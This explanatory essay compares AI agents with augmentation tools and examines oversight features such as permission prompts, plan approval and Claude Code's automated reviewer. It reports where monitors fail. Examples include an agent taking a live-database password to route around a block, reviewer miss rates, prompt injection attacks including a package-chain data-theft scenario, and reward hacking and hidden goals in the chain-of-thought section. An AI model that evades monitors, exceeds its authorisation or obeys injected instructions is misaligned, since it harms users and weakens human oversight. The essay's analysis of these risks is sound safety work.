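# Adding safety features to dominant AI agents or backing a rival design

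## The two strategies and what makes a design hard to replace

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by choosing and taking actions itself, with a person setting the goal. An augmentation tool is an AI system designed to extend what a person can see, think or make, while that person does and directs the work. The same model can power either one. They differ in how the product around the model is built, particularly in how many decisions the product leaves to the person.

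If agents become the standard way to use AI, they will be the field's design paradigm, the basic form that its products share, as the petrol car became for road transport. People who want AI to stay under human direction could then respond in two ways. Shaping means making the dominant design safer, mainly through oversight features, which let someone see, approve, stop or undo what the agent does. Contesting means backing a rival design, here the augmentation tool, so that it partly or fully replaces the dominant one.

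### One task, done twice

Suppose a small furniture workshop is closing its books for October. To reconcile the accounts, someone has to match every line on the bank statement to an entry in the firm's ledger and explain any mismatches. One of the statement's 240 lines is a £340 payment to a timber supplier whose invoice was for £400.

With an agent, the owner types a single request. The agent drafts a plan (import the statement, match by date and amount, investigate the leftovers, post corrections) and waits for the owner to accept it, a step known as plan approval. It then works through the lines alone, deciding what counts as a match, which leftovers justify a search of the firm's email, and that the missing £60 must be a discount for early payment. Before writing that correction into the ledger, it shows a permission prompt, which asks the owner to approve this one action. A checkpoint,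 in this case a saved copy of the ledger, lets the owner undo all the changes. An automated reviewer, a second AI system that checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe, stops an attempt to alter the supplier's bank details. The owner has set the goal, approved the plan and one correction, and left a few hundred smaller decisions to the agent, including which discrepancies to report.

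With an augmentation tool, the firm's bookkeeper sets the statement beside the ledger and starts where she likes. The tool shades likely matches and gives a reason for each, and she accepts or rejects them. At the £340 line she asks for the history, and the tool shows the invoice, the last six payments to that supplier and the delivery note. She remembers that two boards arrived split, works out that the supplier credited £60 for them, and writes the entry herself. The tool still has some influence, since the shading draws her eye to some pairs over others. The job takes her an afternoon, while the owner using the agent spent ten minutes. But the agent's discount theory was plausible but wrong, and an owner who had not seen the delivery note had little reason to reject it.

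### From operator to observer

Many products fall somewhere between these two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels, each named after the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper takes one request, for a study of generative AI's effect on the American economy, through all five levels while keeping the model, its tools and its computer the same. The workshop's accounts would work as an example too.

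| Level | The person's role | What happens at the £340 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and drives the work; the AI helps on request or offers suggestions | The bookkeeper finds the mismatch and asks for the supplier's history |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit what the AI does or take over at any time | The AI matches routine lines while the bookkeeper keeps the odd ones |
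| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; the AI plans and executes | The AI asks how the firm treats short payments, then writes the entry |
| 4. Approver | Responds only when the AI meets a blocker or wants sign-off on a consequential action | The AI settles on "discount" and asks for a yes |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The AI posts the entry and logs it |

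Feng and colleagues call systems at all five levels agents. If we distinguish agents from augmentation tools, though, level 1 is clearly a tool, level 2 is borderline, and levels 3 to 5 are agents. The owner's product, with its plan approval and permission prompt, belongs somewhere between levels 3 and 4.

Their central claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A capable model can still consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on an easy job. Usage data in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) give this some support. The report compared work that people did with Claude models in the company's chat and Cowork products with work they did in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt. On a five-point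 scale of AI autonomy, Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and it was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models. Product design may not explain the whole gap, since people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code. But if capability alone determined autonomy, the gap should have nearly disappeared among the Sonnet conversations. This helps anyone backing a rival design, because that design can use the best models too.

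### How a design locks in

Even if developers can build at any level, a rival to the agent may need more than a good product and some customers, because of lock-in. Lock-in means that a design keeps winning because so much has been built around it, even where another might have served better. The classic model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which showed that when each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can commit a whole economy to one of them, and not necessarily the better one.

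In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Half have a natural taste for the first and half for the second. A buyer's payoff is that taste plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. Write *p* for what a buyer's preferred design is worth before anyone has adopted it, *q* for the other design, and *r* for the bonus per adopter. If *m* people have adopted the preferred design and *n* the other, the buyer compares *p* + *rm* with *q* + *rn*, and deserts the preferred design once

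*n* − *m* > (*p* − *q*) / *r*.

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, once one technology's lead is large enough, every newcomer chooses it whatever their taste, and the lead can only grow.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example that can be applied to agents and augmentation tools. Each buyer values the preferred design at 10 and the other at 8, and every ten adopters of a design add 1 to its value. A lead of 20 adopters (2 divided by 0.1) therefore offsets a buyer's preference for the other design. Suppose 80 people have bought agents and 55 have bought tools. Someone who prefers tools would still buy an agent, because the agent is now worth 16 to them and the tool 15.5. Until one side reaches the 20-adopter lead, the contest amounts to a series of coin tosses, and a side that is ten ahead has about a three in four chance of taking the entire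 market.

Nobody loses much there, since neither design is better for everyone. Arthur's other set of payoffs, in which all buyers have the same tastes, is more troubling. Design A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while design B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Every buyer therefore chooses A. Yet after 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31 with the same following. To win the next buyer for B, a backer would then have to cover a difference of 15, compared with 6 at the start. No one has shown that agents and augmentation tools have payoffs like these, but if they do, the difference a backer must cover grows as more buyers adopt A.

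Arthur (1983) argues in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded technology, but large ones can shift the market towards it and drive out the dominant one. He also argues that two technologies can coexist if the gains from adoption level off or if each suits different conditions. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because they handled different grades of cotton.

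Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, think the second set of payoffs proves very little. The owner of design B can sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later, and buyers who can foresee what B will be worth with a hundred users will choose it at once. In their example, VHS video recorders overtook Sony's Beta format, despite Beta's two-year start, because VHS tapes ran longer. Puffert answers that people rarely have such foresight about new products in untested markets, which describes AI products rather well. The ownership argument is also weaker here because an owner can recover only the benefits customers will pay for. If human direction of AI mainly protects people other than the buyer, say by making accidents rarer, that protection gives the maker of an augmentation tool no commercial reason to subsidise it.

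### What holds agents in place

In *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, Foxon (2002) lists the sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified: economies of scale, learning effects, network effects, and expectations that become firmer as adoption spreads. AI agents already benefit from most of these.

The learning that makes a design hard to replace starts with training methods. Code either passes its tests or fails, and Microsoft argues that this let coding agents check their own work and learn from the results without a human in the loop. Test results reward an agent for finishing the job by itself. It is much harder to automatically grade an AI system on whether a bookkeeper understands her accounts after using it.

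Benchmarks push developers in the same direction. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that an early Claude model solved 1.96% of the 2,294 real software problems in SWE-bench, and that a later system reached 12.5% by giving its model an interface designed for agents. Engineers worked on what raised the score. Feng and colleagues suspect that the habit of scoring AI on unaided task completion partly explains why developers keep aiming at automation. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person stands by to help and testers record the least involvement the agent needs to reach a set score. This would still measure how little help the agent needs rather than how much it helps.

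Integrations with other software create network effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that AI systems use to call outside software, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools that developers have built for it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) goes further and describes applications in which agents supply the core logic and conventional software remains largely as tools for them to call. A workshop that rebuilt its accounting system this way would find it hard to remove the agent. Some integrations would still be useful without an agent, however, because a connection that fetches invoices for an agent can also fetch them for a bookkeeper.

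Habit also makes a design hard to replace. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and people who have arranged half their working week around delegation will want a reason to stop. Investment is another obstacle. Microsoft urges companies to build the checks, dashboards and feedback signals that let one person supervise many agents, and a firm that later switched designs could recover little of that spending. Microsoft also found that 65% of AI users fear falling behind if they do not adapt quickly. This fear illustrates the expectations effect, since people who believe a design will win have a reason to adopt it now.

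### Three responses to a locked-in system

Unruh (2002) examined how countries that depend on fossil fuels could end that dependence. He argued that the technology and the institutions around it had developed together and now reinforced each other. He distinguished three policy responses, which Carley summarises in *Historical analysis of U.S. electricity markets*. An "end-of-pipe" policy treats the emissions without changing the system. A "continuity" policy changes components but keeps the overall architecture, and a "discontinuity" policy replaces the architecture.

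Shaping covers the first two. An automated reviewer that blocks a bad payment, or a checkpoint that reverses it, deals with the agent's harmful output without changing how the agent works. Plan approval alters a component, because the agent must now stop and produce a plan that a person can read and refuse. Contesting is discontinuity, because the bookkeeper and her tool do the job instead of the agent. Shaping also reduces the harm from each use of a hazardous technology, while contesting reduces exposure, the amount of use.

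Some designs are hard to place on this ladder. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing human checkpoints into an application's specification, along with a "behavioral envelope" that limits what its agents may do, and enforcing both from outside the agents. This is thorough, but it still counts as shaping because agents remain at the centre. A level 2 product is more ambiguous. If agent makers gradually added shared editing and easy takeover until the bookkeeper was again doing the difficult half of the work, they would have achieved much of what contesting is meant to achieve.

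Unruh thought that escaping lock-in would probably require forces from outside the system. Carley is more hopeful. She traced the American electricity industry from the late nineteenth century and found that it was becoming less carbon-intensive without any extraordinary event, under pressure from the same kinds of actors (firms, governments and customers) that had built the old system. She cautions that a historical study cannot establish causes, and the industry had not fully escaped lock-in when she wrote. If she is right, contesting can make progress without an AI disaster to discredit agents.

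### How far agents dominate in late 2026

According to *Unlocking Clean Energy* in Issues in Science and Technology, lock-in begins with a "dominant design" that captures most of its market. Agents come closest to this in coding, though they are still well short of a majority. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, use coding agents. But Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents improve so quickly that any such count is soon out of date.

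Developers also rely on agents less than adoption figures suggest. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks when working on production software for businesses. One said a typical run lasted a "few dozen seconds to a minute".

Agents are much less established outside coding. *How are AI agents used?* cites a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter in which programming accounted for 58% of tokens, the units of text that models process. On Claude's chat service, collaborative use made up 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Those figures slightly overstate how well collaborative use held up, because coding work was moving from the chat service to Claude Code over the same months, as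 Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) notes. Companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface delegate far more. Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automation in September 2025.

Consumers mostly want answers. In Anthropic's June data, explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%) were the most common outputs of personal conversations, and neither normally requires an agent. Office work could shift to agents sooner. Microsoft expects legal, finance and marketing teams to follow programmers once they have defined good work and made it measurable, and says delegation stalls until then. The assumption of lock-in therefore holds better in some markets than in others. A rival coding tool must already overcome users' habits and many existing integrations, while agents for bookkeeping or household use are still gaining their early buyers.

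## Approvals, checkpoints and automated reviewers inside agents

Shaping only works if oversight features catch mistakes in ordinary use. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, so suppose the furniture workshop also has an online shop. The developer who maintains it asks an agent to delete the test orders left over from a spring trial and the code that created them. She can control the run at seven points.

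### Before the agent starts

The first is the limits she sets beforehand. Her agent has a deny list of commands it can't run and folders it can't open, and she adds the payments folder to it. She also writes a rule in the instructions file the agent reads at the start of each session, saying that it must never delete a real customer's order. Software enforces the deny list whatever the model does, but the written rule works only if the model follows it.

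At this stage she sees nothing of the run, so she can guard only against failures she has already imagined. A deny list can protect a folder, but it cannot distinguish a real order from a test one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security rules that developers write in such files have a matching control in the product. An automated count put the share at 16.6%, but this was too high because only about a third of the matches agreed with human labels. Software can also set tight limits for each task, but it sometimes removes permissions the task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. Some of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* spent a lot of time on such settings, while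 others just used the defaults.

Plan approval comes next. The agent proposes to find the test orders, delete them, remove the code and run the shop's tests. The developer reads the plan in ordinary language while it is still easy to change, which makes this a good time to catch misunderstandings. If the plan treats every order under £1 as a test, she rejects it because the shop sells wood samples for 50p. She cannot catch what the plan leaves out, such as which copy of the database the agent will use, and her approval does not ensure that the agent will follow the plan. Several of the interviewed developers did more than approve plans. They drafted them with the agent and split the work into pieces they could test separately, and one wrote the crucial lines of code by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding the task.

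### While the agent works

When permission prompts appear during the work, the developer can catch an obviously wrong command, such as one that deletes every order. She will struggle to judge a command that runs a long script, or to notice when a series of individually harmless steps adds up to a harmful one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns that prompts can be too frequent or too technical, or can arrive after the decision that mattered. How much a single approval authorises also depends on how the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mouse click shows little about its purpose, while a typed command is often easier to audit but usually gives the agent more direct power over files and networks.

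An automated reviewer can answer these prompts in her place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that sorts actions into three tiers. Auto mode immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review those later. Everything else, including typed commands and web requests, goes to a second model. That model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and it reasons at length only about actions that fail this check. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

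The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It withholds the contents because an attacker could hide instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection. But without the contents, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

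Suppose the agent cannot reach the test database, finds a password for the live one in a settings file and tries to use it. The reviewer blocks the attempt because nobody authorised it, gives the reason and lets the agent try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the developer for approval. Until then, she may not need to look at anything. The reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, but not whether the work is correct, so it would have had little reason to stop the bookkeeping agent from recording a £60 discount that never existed.

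The developer can also watch the agent's log and interrupt. This lets her catch a mistake that no rule covers, if she is watching and the agent is slow enough. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion can take less than one second. The interviewed developers rarely watched, partly because the tasks they delegated were small. Some also found that the agent did not recover after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

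### After the agent finishes

Restoring a checkpoint can undo damage that nobody foresaw, as long as someone notices the damage and the checkpoint saved what was affected. It may have saved the shop's code but not its database. No checkpoint can recall emails that the shop automatically sends customers when it deletes their orders. Zhu and Cai point out that coding suits rollback unusually well because developers can see exactly what changed and can often reverse it. Anthropic sampled nearly a million agent actions taken through its programming interface and judged only 0.8% irreversible, though a single irreversible action can do serious damage.

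Easy rollback also makes other kinds of approval possible. In most of the systems that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares, an approver decides on each command. If the approver blocks one, the software rolls it back and tells the agent why. Another system, YoloFS, blocks nothing. After every command, it gives the agent a summary of what changed and tools for reversing it, and the user receives the result at the end. Judging what a command has done should be easier than predicting it from the command's text.

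Final review is the last point of control. The developer sees the changed lines and test results and can catch faulty code, but she did not write the code and may understand it only superficially. One interviewed developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Each correction restarts the review, because the agent may have altered something else. Some interviewees still read every line of important code. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary. Interviewees also tended to trust the agent when they knew least about the subject. One shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

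### 1,053 people and one dangerous command

The largest test of permission prompts appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

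The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked 137 of the same commands. The reviewer also blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

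If every command had needed approval from both a human and the automated reviewer, 943, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than with the automated reviewer alone and 76 points more than with human review alone.

People were also a weak backup when the reviewer failed. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their errors were unrelated to the reviewer's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Six is a small count, but the difference suggests that some commands look harmless to both people and the reviewer.

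The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early in a session.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer prompts. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked no loss of their own work and had no particular knowledge of which files mattered. By contrast, the developer of the workshop's shop would probably recognise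 her own live database. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so auto mode's 89% is impressive only if it rarely blocks harmless work. The 0.4% figure suggests that it rarely does, but that figure came from an earlier test on Anthropic's own staff.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated review beats asking people to approve everything. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the testers' lack of involvement would need to have had a very large effect to reverse the result.

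### How people use approvals in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness. It is worrying because people in the experiment also approved the commands they should have rejected.

Users give plans the attention they don't give permission prompts, and reject 39% of them. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user already has opinions on. Many of those rejections presumably mean "do it another way" rather than "this is dangerous", so the figure is better evidence of attention than of accidents avoided.

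Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For many people, then, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is very little review. While running, auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the reviewer.

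Anthropic also compared harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval, and their accidents would be more serious whatever effect the approval prompts had.

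Manual approval is becoming the exception. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, although some configurations, including one for health data, still started with manual approval.

### What the automated reviewer misses

The reviewer does best when an action is dangerous regardless of what the user wanted. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and improvements made in response cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with paid testers, it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

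In most of those misses, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It found apparent permission but did not check whether that permission covered the damage the action could do. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

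In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 128 tasks that made the user's goal clear but left open how far the agent could go to achieve it. Auto mode missed about four-fifths of the actions that went too far. This was partly because more than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which fall in the second tier, so the reviewer never checks them. Agents often turned to such edits when the usual command was unavailable. The reviewer also missed about 70% of the actions that went too far among those it did check. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. It also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

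These tests differ too much to be placed on a single scale, but they suggest that the reviewer is much less reliable when safety depends on what the user meant. Users know their own intentions better than any model does, which is a reason to save their attention for questions about those intentions and let software handle commands that nobody would want.

Prompt injection is a different problem, because an attacker is trying to take control of the agent. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. With permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against its newest models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about the reviewer. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto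 mode could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals the user's data. He proposes running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which means relying on limits set beforehand.

### From approving to interrupting

Approving actions is one way to supervise an agent, and people seem to rely on it less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users are changing how they supervise rather than giving up on it. It argues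 that laws should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. A rise from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms, but it still leaves about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The reasons for interrupting matter more. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These reasons suggest that people are directing the work, which is valuable, but they are not evidence that people stop dangerous actions in time.

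Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder. Among the actions that Anthropic sampled from its programming interface, humans were involved in 87% of the simplest and 67% of those serving complex goals. Complex work has more steps to approve, and it may attract users who already trust the agent.

### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

There is a deeper objection to relying on human supervision than that tired people click "yes". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial automation in 1983, called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and knows about what is going on. Yet the operator must take over when the machine fails, which is when skill and knowledge matter most.

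Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because the user must judge whether each step is safe while trying to get something done, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. With practice she learns to take shortcuts, and because she no longer does the work herself, she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to notice mistakes. Newcomers may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later agents become harder to oversee, even if nobody intended that.

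They propose six groups of remedies:

- **Friction:** users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design:** people review related changes together and sign off only on what needs judgement, while software checks the rest.
- **Monitoring:** an organisation looks for falling review times and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
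- **Training:** people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Workload:** overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design:** reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving the work and face no pressure to maximise output.

They concede that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that agents act, whereas search engines return results for a person to judge. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that tools cannot make up for long sessions or reviewers' lack of expertise.

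Anthropic's experiment, in effect a planted-error test on 1,053 people, strongly supports part of this argument. People missed most of the errors, and missed more as the prompts piled up. But the experiment does not show that overseeing agents erodes skill. A drop within one session is fatigue, which a break might cure. Erosion would mean that the same people got worse over months of using agents, compared with similar people who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues mostly infer erosion from research on other kinds of automation and AI use, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The February data fit their argument less well because experienced users interrupted more, though frequent interruption does not prove that someone would notice a subtle error.

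Automated review partly fits their proposal, which includes software checks for matters that need no judgement. Both sides agree that nobody should have to read every command, but they differ over how to use the attention this frees. In auto mode, the developer can turn to something else entirely, and Bainbridge's irony then applies with more force. When the automated reviewer blocks the agent three times in a row and the product finally prompts her, the situation is already unusual, and she has to work out what has gone wrong when she may not have followed the work for an hour.

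A large company could reduce that risk by rotating its staff and planting errors. A workshop with one developer has nobody to rotate, and the person who approves the agent's work also wants it finished. The only realistic remedies for small firms are those built into the product.

### How often an agent should ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, treat the allocation of human attention as a problem of game theory. At each step, an agent chooses whether to act alone ("play") or defer ("ask"), while a person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In every other case, the agent's proposed action goes ahead. In the simplest version, both players receive the same reward,

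reward = −*λV* − *aA* − *bO*,

where *V* is 1 if an unsafe action happens, *A* is 1 if the agent asks and *O* is 1 if the person oversees, and each is otherwise 0. The numbers *λ*, *a* and *b* are the costs of these three things.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking cannot make the person worse off. First, each player's expected reward must split into a shared part and a part that the player's own choices cannot affect. If the agent gains by not asking, the shared part must have risen, and the person gains the same amount from it. Second, the rest of the person's reward must not fall when the agent asks less. Both conditions hold automatically when the agent and the person have identical rewards, but the result is then close to obvious, because anything good for the agent is also good for the person.

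They also tested whether two players could learn to cooperate in this way, using 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools on vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a confirmed guest list. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, which is close to ideal. However, a second language model played the human, and the scenarios guaranteed a safe step whenever the agent asked and the overseer responded.

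Real people offer no such guarantee, which changes how often asking is worthwhile. In another of their experiments, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing carry a penalty of 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total. For a single step with those penalties, if the overseer catches every unsafe action, asking is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%. If the overseer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of harm must exceed about 2.9%. At the 5% catch rate of people who have seen 50 prompts, it must exceed 8%. Asking too often therefore makes each question less useful, which is a good reason for an agent to ask rarely and about things the user can judge.

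### A machine checking a machine

An automated reviewer does carry out some human decisions. Companies can add their own rules, including some that the reviewer may never waive, and the reviewer checks the agent's actions against the user's request. A person can still stop the agent, and the agent notifies them when the reviewer keeps blocking its actions. Anthropic also tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

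On the other hand, most users did not write the rules. The product comes with more than twenty reasons to block an action, and Anthropic chose them. Anthropic also makes both the agent and the reviewer, so the two may share blind spots. Zhu and Cai argue that a critic working from the same misleading context as the agent is not an external verifier. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer partly addresses this problem, but it cannot remove errors that both models learned in training.

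The closest comparison may be a spending limit on a company card. Someone decides in advance which purchases to block, and nobody approves each purchase within the limit. This is a form of human control, and the evidence favours it over permission prompts for preventing obvious accidents. But it does little to keep the work itself under human direction, because the agent still makes every choice that the rules allow.

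Plan approval and the agent's own questions return some of those choices to the user. In Anthropic's February data, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to let the user choose between approaches, the most common reason. A reviewer that checks only for danger would have let the agent make those choices itself.

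## Readable plans and reasoning as a safety feature

Plan approval is possible only because an agent built on a language model can write a plan that a person can read. Other powerful AI systems have often lacked this ability. When AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, made its 37th move in a famous match, live commentators took it for a mistake. The move turned out to be pivotal, but the program left no readable record of its reasons.

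A language-model agent leaves much more behind, usually including its intermediate reasoning (known as its chain of thought), a plan, and notes on what it has found. The workshop agent's text, for example, probably included a guess that the missing £60 was a discount for early payment. The bookkeeper could have corrected that guess in seconds, but in the finished ledger she would see only a discount.

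The chain of thought is useful evidence because the model needs it to do the work. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can think only so far in a single step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. To solve harder problems, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. A model that leaves a necessary step out of this working may not reach the answer, whereas it could leave anything out of an explanation written afterwards.

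### The argument in 2023

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model and agents built on it often failed, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He was comparing systems of equal capability, such as two that can close the workshop's books equally well. One is a very large model that produces the finished ledger in one go. The other is a program that calls a smaller model many times to match lines, search for invoices and propose corrections, with each call passing its result to the next in ordinary language. Christiano thought that the more a system resembled the second, the safer it would be.

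Christiano gave several reasons. The agent would choose each step by predicting what a human would approve of, so it would avoid steps that people would find unacceptable. Nobody would have to define a numerical target for the whole job, which would remove a common cause of reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. A smaller model would also be less likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing something else, and people could inspect or change the work at every handover. He thought agents might become as useful as humans before serious reward hacking appeared.

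He was unsure whether speeding up the development of AI agents would be good overall, and he discouraged anyone from doing so as a safety strategy, since companies would improve them anyway.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a bolder version of the argument in the same year. They describe a "language agent" as keeping its beliefs, goals and plans in files written in ordinary language, which a program consults whenever the agent has to act. Their main example was a simulated town called Smallville, where each resident had a written backstory and a running record of memories. A language model used these to plan the resident's next day. One resident woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for votes, and anyone could read his files to find out why.

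Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents ease three problems: developers can state a goal in words instead of approximating it with a reward, the agent can distinguish its goals from the means of reaching them, and people can explain its behaviour by its reasons. They started from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that humanity would catastrophically lose control of AI with general human-level abilities if it built such AI. They thought language agents should cut that risk roughly tenfold.

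Critics doubted that companies would keep building agents this way. They expected reinforcement learning to take over because it was the fastest way to build a capable agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the result, the written steps need not stay readable or complete. Christiano replied that training on results would probably add little. He was willing to bet instead on a widening gap between what models could do immediately and what they could do by writing out their reasoning.

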